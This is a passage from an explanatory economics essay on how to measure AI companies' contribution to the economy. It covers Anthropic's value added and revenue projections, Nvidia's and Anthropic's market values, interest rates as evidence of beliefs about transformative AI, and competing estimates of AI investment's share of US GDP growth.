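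| Fourth of 2025 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| First of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Second of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Third of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 7.1 |

By this method, Anthropic's value added was negative at the end of 2025, although its revenue was growing extremely fast. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by $5.4 billion but value added rose by only $1.1 billion. Much of the gain went to suppliers because Anthropic had bought $5 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones.

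The 2025 figure is negative because it treats all of the computing as an intermediate input. Counting model training as investment instead adds the cost of the training to the lab's output. With a share s of the third quarter's computing going to training, value added is

4.3 + 9.9 × s

If s is a half, value added is $9.3 billion, more than double the first estimate. Researchers' pay for training work is also part of the model's cost, so adding $1.5 billion for it would raise the total to $10.8 billion. The range from $4.3 billion to $10.8 billion comes almost entirely from an accounting choice and a guess about s, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for a lab's contribution to GDP.

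### Like with like

American GDP is about $32 trillion a year, or $8 trillion a quarter. Anthropic's value added in the third quarter was about 0.05% of GDP if training is counted as an expense, and about 0.12% if half of the computing is counted as investment. Dividing its revenue by GDP gives 0.21%, which is wrong for the same reason as the 77% in the invented economy. The US also publishes quarterly GDP at an annual rate, four times what the country produced in the quarter, so dividing a lab's quarterly revenue by the published number gives a ratio four times too small.

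Revenue can properly be compared with an industry's gross output. Both count sales before subtracting purchases, so the shares of all the firms in the industry add up to 100%. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that firms that produce AI models now account for "a noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. Software is the natural industry to choose, since Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company under the code for packaged software.

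Revenue and output also have to cover the same period. If an industry had gross output of $700 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion over the twelve months to September would be 5% of it. The October run rate of $81 billion would be nearly 12%, but it is one month's revenue annualized, while the output figure covers a full year.

A rising share of gross output still needs some care. When a software company starts to build its product on Claude, the industry's gross output includes both Anthropic's sale and the software company's sale, so it can grow even if the final customers spend the same as before. Carollo and colleagues also judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far, and they see no conflict with the fast growth of the labs. (Growth theorists do divide an industry's sales by GDP, but they use the result as a weight for the industry's productivity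 gains, not as its share of the economy.)

### Extrapolating revenue to a share of GDP

AI labs' revenue has grown so quickly that projections can show it reaching a large part of the economy, but the result depends almost entirely on the growth rate chosen. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The table extends that figure three years, to the third quarter of 2029, under different growth rules that all come from the same accounts.

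| Growth rule | Annual revenue in late 2029 |
|---|---|
| 12.3-fold each year, as over the past year | $125 trillion |
| 47% each quarter, as in the latest quarter | $6.8 trillion |
| Quarterly growth keeps shrinking as it did between the second and third quarters | $90 billion |

The first result is about the size of the whole world's GDP today, so that growth rate has to end well before 2029. The third result already looks too low. Growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If it kept falling by the same proportion, revenue would run at about $80 billion a year in the fourth quarter, but the run rate had passed that by the end of October.

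The middle result is harder to dismiss. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, $6.8 trillion of revenue would require $3.9 trillion of computing a year, more than twice what Bain expects the entire industry to spend on infrastructure in 2031. The two figures are not quite comparable, because rent for computing also covers electricity and the cloud provider's profit. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023, so it has sustained very fast growth before. It could also earn more from each dollar of computing, as it did between late 2025 and mid-2026. But a revenue extrapolation should include an explanation of where the computing will come from, and few of the charts in circulation do.

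If Anthropic's revenue reached $6.8 trillion, it would equal about 19% of American GDP, which would be about $36.5 trillion by then. But the company's contribution to GDP is its value added, not its revenue. If value added stayed at a quarter of revenue, it would be $1.7 trillion, or about 5% of GDP. Counting half of the spending on computing as investment would raise that to about 10%. Some customers would be abroad, but this does not affect the calculation as long as the lab does its work in the US.

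### New output and redirected spending

Value added still doesn't measure how much larger AI makes the economy, because a lab can grow by taking business from other companies. An advertiser who moves $100 from a search engine to a chatbot adds $100 to AI revenue without increasing total spending.

Much of the future AI revenue that Bain describes would replace existing spending or come out of savings. The advertising chatbots would replace much of web search. The $900 billion for physical AI assumes a 10% cut in the costs of research and manufacturing. If the $900 billion is the saving itself, it is a ceiling on what AI providers could charge, since a manufacturer won't pay more for a tool than the tool saves. Bain also mentions drug discovery and new battery materials, which look more like new output. In its 2025 version, Bain found that even if American companies moved all the money they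 spend on their own servers to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI, there would be a shortfall of $800 billion against the $2 trillion. Most of the other $1.2 trillion would therefore be money that companies already spend or would save.

Dina reports Bain's view that funding the 2031 figure of $6 trillion would require about one percentage point of extra global GDP growth a year. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion, and an extra point a year for five years would raise it by 5.1%, or about $6.1 trillion. The two amounts are so close that Bain seems to have counted every dollar of AI revenue as a dollar of new output. If half of the revenue replaced other suppliers' sales, about half a point of extra growth a year would be enough.

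How much output AI adds depends on what happens to the people and equipment it replaces. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year to customer-service staff, then replaces them with an AI service that costs $400,000 and does the job equally well. As with the law firm in the invented economy, the switch itself only moves value added, here $400,000, from the buyer to its suppliers, so GDP stays the same. AI revenue is $400,000 whatever the former staff do next. If they find jobs where they produce as much as before, GDP rises by $1 million, minus what the chips and engineers behind the AI service would have produced elsewhere. If they stay unemployed, GDP doesn't rise.

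## What does an AI company's market value tell us?

When Nvidia's market value reached $5.5 trillion in May 2026, Duprey's *Nvidia Hits $5.5 Trillion* reported that only the US and China had a larger GDP. Germany's GDP was the next largest, at about $5 trillion. Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year was nearly $216 billion, so at that pace the company would need about 25 years to sell $5.5 trillion of products. The article warns that market value and GDP "are not interchangeable", but a picture caption in it puts Nvidia above the UK, France and Japan combined, even though their GDPs add up to $11.7 trillion in the article's own table.

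### Comparing like with like

Nvidia's market value is a stock, so it should be compared with another stock. The shares of all companies listed in Japan were worth roughly $7 trillion at the end of 2025, and Nvidia was worth about three-quarters as much. This is arguably more startling than the headline, and the comparison is meaningful because both values reflect what investors would pay for future profits. Japan's national wealth, which also includes its homes, land, roads and machines, is more than $25 trillion, or roughly five times Nvidia's value in May.

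Profit is earned over a period, so its national counterpart is national income, which is what a country's residents earn in a year. Nvidia reported a net profit of $65.3 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, or $261 billion a year at that pace. This is about 6% of Japan's national income, which is close to its GDP. Value added is a better comparison than profit because it includes pay, as national income does. Nvidia had an operating profit of $77.5 billion and operating expenses of only $9.2 billion, so its value added for the quarter was probably between $80 billion and $90 billion. At that pace, its value added over a year would be 7–8% of Japan's GDP, which is a lot for one company but far less than "bigger than Japan" implies.

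### Market value as discounted profit

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Investors pay less than a dollar for a dollar of profit next year, because they have to wait for it and it may never arrive. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return they require for waiting and for taking the risk. If a company will make a profit of P next year, and investors expect that profit to grow at a rate g every year after that, its value is

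V = P/(1 + r) + P(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + P(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = P / (r − g)

Each term is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before, so the sum is finite only if g is smaller than r. (Strictly, P is the profit that owners can take out. A company that has to reinvest most of its profit in order to grow is worth less than the formula gives.)

Suppose P is 50, r is 8% and g is 5%. The company is worth 50/0.03, or about 1,667. If investors come to expect growth of 6%, its value rises by half to 50/0.02, or 2,500. It still has the same staff, factories and sales as the day before, and GDP has not changed.

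Value would also rise to 2,500 if expected growth stayed at 5% and the discount rate fell from 8% to 7%. A higher share price could therefore mean that investors expect more profit, or only that they will accept a lower return.

A company's market value is a guess about its profits, including those far beyond the next few years. A Barchart article about a viral comparison between Nvidia and India instead describes it as a guess about what the company could produce "over the next few years". In the example with 5% growth, 87% of the company's value comes from profits more than five years away. Nobody knows much about the AI industry of 2032, so it isn't surprising that these values move so much.

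### When the price falls

Nvidia was worth about $5.8 trillion in October 2026. On 19 November, the Associated Press put its value at $3.6 trillion. Part of the fall came in the week that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026), the company had lost about $800 billion that week by the opening of trading on 12 November.

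The total fall of $2.2 trillion is about half of Japan's yearly GDP, but the world did not lose $2.2 trillion of goods, and the chips Nvidia had sold still worked. On 17 November the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 20% from the previous quarter and 103% from a year earlier. That quarter ended before the resignation, so the report can't show whether customers have since bought less. A fall in share prices can still reduce output later, for instance if shareholders who feel poorer spend less.

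We can run the formula backwards to see which beliefs investors would have had to change. With yearly profit of $261 billion and a discount rate of 8%, a value of $5.8 trillion implies that profit will grow by 3.5% a year forever, and a value of $3.6 trillion implies 0.7%. Both rates look strange for a company whose sales doubled in a year. More likely, investors expect profit to rise for a while and then drop when chips are no longer scarce, which a formula with one constant growth rate can't describe. Or they may have kept their forecasts and raised the discount rate to nearly 11%, because a company that has just lost its founder seems riskier.

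### Anthropic's share offering

A company's market value can be much larger than the amount investors paid in the share sale that set it. In its November 2026 offering, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81 billion. At that price the whole company was worth $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares, so investors in the offering bought a little over 5% of it.

Market value is the price of the latest trade multiplied by the total number of shares, including the billions that nobody traded. Amazon, Google and the founders could not all have sold at the first day's closing price of $97.17, because there were not enough buyers at that price. Someone who wanted to buy the whole company would have had to offer a higher price, because the owners who had not sold at $97 were the ones who thought it was worth more.

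Even the number of shares is uncertain. The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close, but Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported $1.3 trillion for the same day at a final share price of $97, which implies about 13.4 billion shares. The most likely explanation is that only one count includes shares that staff and lenders have a right to receive later. The $450 billion gap is larger than the $260 billion in value that Anthropic lost that afternoon.

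Investors who bought at $83 had gained about $14 billion on paper by the close, while anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost 13%. Neither result affects GDP. The $81 billion doesn't count toward GDP either, because Anthropic exchanged shares for cash. That money adds to GDP when Anthropic spends it on something produced in the US, such as a data center. The bankers' fees do count, as a service.

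In its previous funding round, Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its value at the first day's close was 81% higher, although the company had made an operating loss in its latest quarter. The formula can't use a loss as P, but it can show how much profit would justify the price later. Suppose that investors require 10% a year, that Anthropic pays them nothing for five years, and that its profit then grows by 4% a year. The profit it needs in the sixth year is

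$1.75 trillion × 1.10⁵ × (0.10 − 0.04) ≈ $169 billion

This is about two-thirds of what Nvidia earns now. If investors require 12%, the answer is $247 billion.

A market value of $1.75 trillion reflects an average over everything that might happen, so investors can pay this price even if most of them think Anthropic will probably earn less than $169 billion. For example, a one-in-three chance of earning $507 billion, and otherwise nothing, would justify the same price.

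### Why capability and market value diverge

A company's profit depends on how much better its product is than the alternatives. Suppose an AI model saves its users $200 billion a year and costs $40 billion a year to run. If only one lab has such a model, it can charge nearly $200 billion and keep almost $160 billion. If a second lab releases an equally good model, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to $40 billion, and most of the gain goes to users. Both labs now have the capability, but together they are worth much less than the first lab was on its own.

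Scarcity has the reverse effect. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to make its chips, partly because customers can't buy enough comparable chips elsewhere. If rivals caught up and Nvidia had to halve its prices, selling the same chips as in its latest quarter would bring in $57.9 billion instead of $115.8 billion, while its costs would stay the same. Operating profit would drop by about three-quarters, from $77.5 billion to $19.6 billion. Nvidia's market value would probably collapse, even though AI labs could buy computing power more cheaply than ever.

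Investors may also buy shares to protect themselves against AI. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, describes buying technology shares as a partial hedge against AI replacing his own job. If many people think this way, they will accept a lower expected return on these shares, which means a smaller r in the formula. Fear of AI would then raise share prices even if no one expected higher profits.

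A new model should also move share prices only if it is better or worse than investors expected. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Nvidia sells chips to several AI labs, so its shares should respond to many kinds of AI news. Neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved much differently around these dates than around random ones, apart from brief periods early in the weeks they studied.

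### Interest rates as evidence of beliefs about AI

Andrews and Farboodi were mainly interested in government bonds. A bond's payments are fixed and do not depend on which AI company wins, so its price changes only when investors change how they value future money. Beliefs about AI could affect that value. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years, or to be dead, have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more interest.

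Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, built a method for forecasting AI on this reasoning. They consider two outcomes, AI that raises world GDP growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction, and argue that an expectation of either should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The simplest version is an equation that economists call the Ramsey rule:

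real interest rate = ρ + γg + δ

g is now the expected growth of consumption, ρ is people's impatience, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. With growth of 2% and a 2% yearly chance of extinction, the interest rate is 5%.

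The rule also shows why share prices are a poor guide to the same beliefs. For a company whose profit grows in line with the economy, and leaving aside risk, r − g equals ρ + δ + (γ − 1)g. If γ is 1, faster growth has no effect on the company's value, because the higher discount rate cancels out the higher profits. If γ is 2, ρ is 1% and there is no extinction risk, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% raises r − g from 3% to 6%, which halves the value. Chow and colleagues conclude that the effect of advanced AI on share prices is ambiguous.

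They tested whether interest rates follow growth by comparing the yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada with GDP growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who holds it until it is repaid. Higher real yields tended to come before faster growth. They found similar results in 89 countries, using real interest rates calculated from forecasters' inflation expectations. They describe the comparison of yields with later growth as merely correlational, and none of the data includes an economy growing at 30%.

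At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%, and earlier that year it had been below zero. In an earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for such low rates. Either investors are right and such AI is unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will arrive. ("EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know.) Low rates are good evidence of what investors believed in 2022, but weaker evidence about AI, since bond investors had no special knowledge of it.

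Economists have also objected to the rule. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presented the argument that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new and better products as well as more of the old ones, an extra dollar may be worth more in the future, so people would want to save. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, the gains go to people who own risky assets, and people who rely on safe bonds expect to consume less. In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), interest rates instead rise before the AI arrives.

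### What happened to bonds when labs released models

Andrews and Farboodi looked at how interest rates changed, which avoided the question of how high they should be. They added up the daily changes in bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. They also used a shorter window of 15 days on each side. To see how often chance alone would produce changes as large, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. As a second check, they kept the release dates and shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days.

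Long-term yields fell around releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. To learn whether good news about AI caused the fall, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. They separated the 17 releases around which the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier from the 13 around which it moved later. The table shows the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

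| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted data, 15 days | Shifted data, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved closer (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved away (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results for the 17 releases are fairly strong in the shorter window and weaker in the longer one. They hold when any single date is removed, but not when some combinations of two or three are removed. More than half of the release dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap, and a regression can only partly separate them. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Outside experts had early access to some models, so information could have leaked, but the early fall may also have had other causes. Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, market volatility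 and the tone of the news, and yields still fell around the 17 releases.

The fall in yields is puzzling because the Ramsey rule predicts that good news about AI will raise them. Taken literally, with γ at 2, the rule implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the rule multiplies growth by γ. It seems odd that investors would respond to faster AI progress by expecting slower growth, so Andrews and Farboodi also discuss models like Maresca's and two other possibilities. AI could enrich wealthy people who save much of what they earn, or it could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative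 AI seriously, but that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

That conclusion seems a little strong for a change of a tenth of a point, when growth of 30% would add 28 points in the example above. In a March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, by contrast, Wachter and Wachter (2026) inferred high expected GDP growth, with large uncertainty, from big technology companies' spending on AI and from industry forecasts, according to Andrews and Farboodi. The executives who approve that spending may be more optimistic than the people who buy government bonds.

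## How much of GDP growth comes from AI investment?

The Harvard economist Jason Furman has published two very different estimates, which are compatible because one is a share of growth and the other compares GDP with what it would have been without the boom. In September 2025 he posted that investment in information processing equipment and software was 4% of American GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year, before subtracting imports, as Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year* reports. Fourteen months later, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that the data center buildout alone had made GDP only about 0.3% larger.

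Other estimates are just as far apart. Carpinelli and colleagues put the share at around 20% for the first three quarters of 2025. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, called the 2025 contribution "basically zero", according to Gizmodo. Federal Reserve Board economists put the contribution at 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annual growth rate in early 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. The investment firm Apollo published *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* in November 2026.

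| Estimate | Period | Subtracts imports? | What the figure is | What counts as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman's post: 92% | First half of 2025 | No | Share of growth | All information processing equipment and software |
| Carpinelli and colleagues: about 20% | First three quarters of 2025 | Yes | Share of growth | The same categories |
| Hatzius: "basically zero" | 2025 | Yes | Contribution to growth | AI investment, mostly equipment |
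| Federal Reserve economists: 0.73 points | First quarter of 2026 | In part | Contribution to growth | Software, computers, data centers, power facilities |
| Apollo: 65% | Latest three quarters | Probably not | Share of growth | AI investment, led by software and computers |
| Furman: 0.3% | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Yes | Level of GDP compared with no boom | Data centers, computers and communications equipment above trend |

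### What an imported server does to GDP

Carpinelli and colleagues put the price of a rack of servers with 72 Nvidia chips at about $3 million. Suppose an American cloud company buys one from a firm that assembles it in Mexico. The rack will last for years, so I, investment, rises by $3 million. It comes from abroad, so M, imports, also rises by $3 million. In the identity GDP = C + I + G + X − M, the change in millions of dollars is

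0 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 3 = 0

Zero is the right answer if nobody in the US produced anything. (Nvidia designed the chips in the US, which complicates the answer, as we will see.)

The −3 only removes a rack that investment had counted as if it were American-made. If the company hadn't imported it, I and M would both be $3 million lower. Economists often call the −3 a "drag" on growth, and Axios writes that AI's contribution would have been larger without it, but this wording is easy to misread.

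The rest of the data center costs about $1.5 million per rack. About $0.1 million of that is for land, which doesn't count toward GDP because the land already existed. If American firms supply everything else, such as the building, power and cooling, GDP rises by about $1.4 million for $4.5 million of spending. It rises by less if some of the cooling or electrical equipment is imported.

Once the rack is running, it can be rented out, at list prices that started at about $6.6 million a year from the big cloud providers in October 2025. If the customers are consumers, government agencies or foreign firms, the rent adds to GDP every year without any new server imports. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore expect the services of new data centers to add about as much to GDP as the investment itself. Their estimate may be optimistic, because long-term contracts are cheaper than list prices and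 many customers are American businesses, whose purchases are intermediate inputs. But a server that adds nothing to GDP when it arrives can still add a good deal later, and estimates based on investment spending leave that out.

### From 92% to 20%

A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP times its own growth rate. Investment in information processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP and grew at annual rates of 36% and 20% in the first two quarters of 2025, or 28% on average, so it contributed about 1.1 percentage points (4% × 28%). Furman's post also gave the growth of GDP without these categories, which was 0.1%. Total growth was therefore about 1.2%, and these categories contributed 92% of it (1.1 / 1.2).

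A different growth figure lowers the share further. Carpinelli and colleagues use rates of −0.6% and 3.8% for the two quarters, which average 1.6%. The difference from 1.2% may come from rounding or data revisions. But 1.1 points out of 1.6 is only about 70%, which is also what the research firm Evercore ISI found without subtracting imports. When growth is low, changing the growth figure by a few tenths of a point can move the share by 20 points.

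Carpinelli and colleagues then subtract imports of technology goods. This lowers the contribution to GDP growth in the first quarter from above 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The contribution is 0.6 in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third.

| | Tech contribution (points) | GDP growth (%) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025, Furman's figures | 1.1 | 1.2 | 92% |
| First half, later growth figures | 1.1 | 1.6 | 70% |
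| First half, after subtracting tech imports | 0.45 | 1.6 | 28% |
| First three quarters, after subtracting tech imports | 0.37 | 2.5 | 15% |

The last row, calculated from their rounded quarterly figures, is a little lower than the "around 20%" in their text. Subtracting imports accounts for the whole fall from 70% to 28%. The further fall to 15% comes from adding a quarter in which GDP grew at a 4.3% rate and tech investment slowed.

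Carpinelli and colleagues also measured production directly by adding up the value added of technology industries. These industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the half-year. The spending-side figure for the same period is 28%; the 20% figure also covers the third quarter. The value-added share is higher because it includes services sold by existing data centers and software firms, as well as new investment. More than half of the second quarter's 0.7 points came from computer systems design and related services, an industry that does a lot of work unrelated to AI.

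The gap between spending growth and production growth was even wider in the second quarter of 2026. Private consumption and fixed investment together grew at a 4.2% rate, according to Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” Upwardly Revised* (2026), while GDP grew at 1.5%. Americans were buying much more, but a good part of it came from abroad. Analysts should use spending growth to judge how strongly AI supports demand and GDP growth to judge how much more the country produces.

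### Why a share of growth can exceed 100%

Two components' shares of GDP growth can add up to more than 100%, because other components can subtract from growth. In the first half of 2025, GDP grew 1.6%. Tech investment before subtracting imports contributed 1.1 points of that, or about 70%, and consumer spending contributed an average of 1.05 points, or 66%. Everything else, including the subtraction of imports, contributed −36%. So "AI drove most of growth" and "consumers drove most of growth" were both true. Apollo's *Similar Contribution to GDP Growth From Consumer Spending and Data Center Investments* (2025) found the two contributions about equal over that half-year, which fits the figures before subtracting imports. After subtracting imports, consumer spending contributed more than twice as much as tech investment, and in the third quarter it contributed 2.4 points, compared with 0.2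 from tech.

Private fixed investment gives an example of a single category with a share above 100%. The figures are from Carpinelli and colleagues.

| Quarter of 2025 | Growth of private fixed investment (%) | Contribution of tech investment (points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.1 | 7.6 | 107% |
| Second | 4.4 | 4.5 | 102% |
| Third | 1.0 | 1.3 | 130% |

Tech's share of growth was highest in the quarter when it contributed least, because homebuilding and other construction were shrinking and total growth was small. The fourth quarter was similar. Investment in computers and communications equipment rose 61% while investment in other equipment fell 17%, according to Pantheon analyst Oliver Allen in Fortune (2026). A rising share can therefore mean that AI is booming or that the rest of the economy is doing badly. When GDP falls, as it did in the first quarter of 2025, the share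 turns negative and is meaningless, so contributions in percentage points are safer to quote.

### Which spending counts as AI

Software is the hardest category to classify. In the second quarter of 2025 it supplied 3.3 of the 4.5 points that tech added to the growth of private fixed investment. Fixed investment is about 17–18% of GDP, so software alone contributed about 0.6 points to GDP growth, as much as all of tech did after subtracting imports. Computers and other hardware contributed almost nothing after the same subtraction. Leaving out ordinary business software therefore gives a result close to Hatzius's estimate of zero. Futurism quotes him as saying the contribution is "much smaller than is often perceived because most AI equipment is imported".

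*How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), from the bank ING, applies several definitions of AI investment to GDP growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. All information processing equipment, software and data center construction accounted for 50% of growth. This includes medical instruments and photocopiers, and a stricter definition with only computers, peripherals and software gave 44%. Subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors lowered the share to 36%. Knightley settles on about a third, assuming that AI explains most of the recent increase in software spending. If AI explains only half of it, the share would be a good deal lower. ING's figures give a rough check on Apollo's 65%, which is higher than even ING's broadest gross measure. Apollo very probably did not subtract imports.

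The Federal Reserve economists' estimate of 0.73 points only partly accounts for imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. For the first quarter of 2026, this subtraction lowered the contribution by 0.45 points, from about 1.18 points (56% of GDP growth) to 0.73 (35%).

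Their appendix shows how they calculate the 0.45. Some imported computers are laptops for households, which count as consumption instead of investment, so Soto and colleagues shrink the import figure by a weight:

w = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

Soto and colleagues calculate the weight w from the country's total trade in both kinds of goods. If w is 0.6, for example, the full subtraction would have been 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75 points, and AI's contribution would be about 0.43 points instead of 0.73. Servers are capital goods and probably account for most of the recent surge in computer imports, so a weight based on total trade removes too little. The estimate also leaves imported transformers and cooling systems in the total. Axios cites research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed that computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports. The estimate is therefore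 closer to halfway between gross and net, and Soto and colleagues call it a rough picture.

The same method gave only 0.14 points for the last quarter of 2025, when the gross contribution was 0.75. Timing may explain some of the jump to 0.73. A server that arrives in December and is installed in a data center in January counts as an import in one quarter and as investment in the next. Total GDP accounts for this by adding the server to inventories in December, but the Federal Reserve estimate does not include inventories.

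Two estimates can look further apart than they are when one is reported for the wrong period. Gizmodo reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of growth in the third quarter of 2025 to AI-related investment. That is hard to reconcile with Carpinelli and colleagues' data, in which tech investment added only about 0.2 points to growth of 4.3% that quarter. The 39% figure would fit the first three quarters taken together much better. The St. Louis study, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), also includes R&D and data centers, which raises the share. For the same three quarters, Allen of Pantheon counted 0.3 points out of 2.5%, or 12%.

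### Levels, growth and a world without the boom

GDP growth at an annual rate of 2.1% in one quarter makes GDP about 0.5% larger, and the 0.73 points in it make GDP about 0.18% larger. Furman's 0.3% is an increase in the level of GDP over a little more than two years, equivalent to about 0.13 points of growth a year. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 0.1 points for AI's net contribution to measured growth. Apollo describes 1.3 points out of "roughly 2%" as cumulative growth over three quarters, but the 2% looks more like an annual rate, since growth at annual rates of 2.1% and 1.5% in the first two quarters of 2026 made GDP only 0.9% larger.

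Furman's estimate also differs from the accounting shares because he modeled what the economy would have been like without the boom. He used FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting.

1. He measured how far spending on data center construction, computers and communications equipment had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the excess was 1.3% of GDP.
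2. He assumed that 75% of the excess was imported equipment, which left about 0.3% of GDP in domestic production.
3. He let the model work out the effects on the rest of the economy. Construction workers and suppliers spend their extra income, which raises GDP further, but the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which reduces housing and other investment.
4. He compared the result with a run of the model without the excess spending.

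In the model, GDP was about 0.3% higher and unemployment about 0.1 points lower. The GDP gain is about the same as the domestic production in step 2, so the effects of the extra spending and the higher interest rates roughly cancelled out. The economy was already near full employment, and a boom in a weak economy would have had a larger effect. Furman stresses that this is only one model, and the trade data suggest that the import share could be higher than 75%, which would make the effect smaller.

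S&P Global made a simpler estimate of GDP without the boom by assuming that several kinds of spending had followed their 2011–2022 trend. Actual GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 points larger than this estimate. The spending included software, R&D and power construction, which Furman leaves out.

A comparison of this kind removes the growth in computer spending that would have happened anyway, while an accounting share credits all of it to AI. The comparison can also allow for investment that AI displaced. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman. Knightley thinks tech spending in effect displaced other business investment. But builders also face high mortgage rates and the end of a subsidised boom in chip factory construction, so we can't tell from the decline alone how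 much of it AI caused. AI could have caused some of it by raising interest rates. Hatzius estimates that the rise in long-term rates since early 2026, which he partly blames on borrowing for AI, will take 0.6% off GDP if it lasts (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). If AI borrowing caused half of that rise, the lost GDP would cancel the 0.3% that Furman finds.

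The difference between levels and growth also explains why Hatzius expects AI's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027 even though investment is still rising rapidly. Suppose AI investment, all of it domestic, is 2% of GDP one year and 2.5% in each of the next two. It adds about half a point to growth in the second year and almost nothing in the third, even though the country builds as many data centers in the third year as in the second. If investment then fell to 2%, it would subtract half a point from growth while computing capacity kept increasing. A fading boost to growth reflects the change in spending and doesn't imply that AI progress has slowed.

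### Spending out of stock market gains

AI also affects GDP indirectly through the wealth effect, in which people may spend more because rising share prices make them feel richer. In Furman's simulation, including the rise in AI stocks roughly doubles the effect of the boom, leaving GDP about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 points lower. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs estimates that the AI wealth effect added 0.4 points to consumer spending growth over the past year, or 0.25% of GDP, which would be more than data centers added to measured growth.

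Knightley estimates that rising household wealth added $144 billion a year to consumer spending, or 0.44% of GDP. Household financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in three and a half years, and he assumes that people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which gives about $500 billion. He treats this as a total for the whole period and spreads it evenly over the years. This seems to confuse a stock with a flow, because estimates of spending out of wealth usually mean extra spending per year for as long as the wealth lasts. On that reading, consumers now spend about $500 billion a year more than they would have, or about 1.5% of GDP, and the effect added roughly 0.44 percentage points to growth each year.

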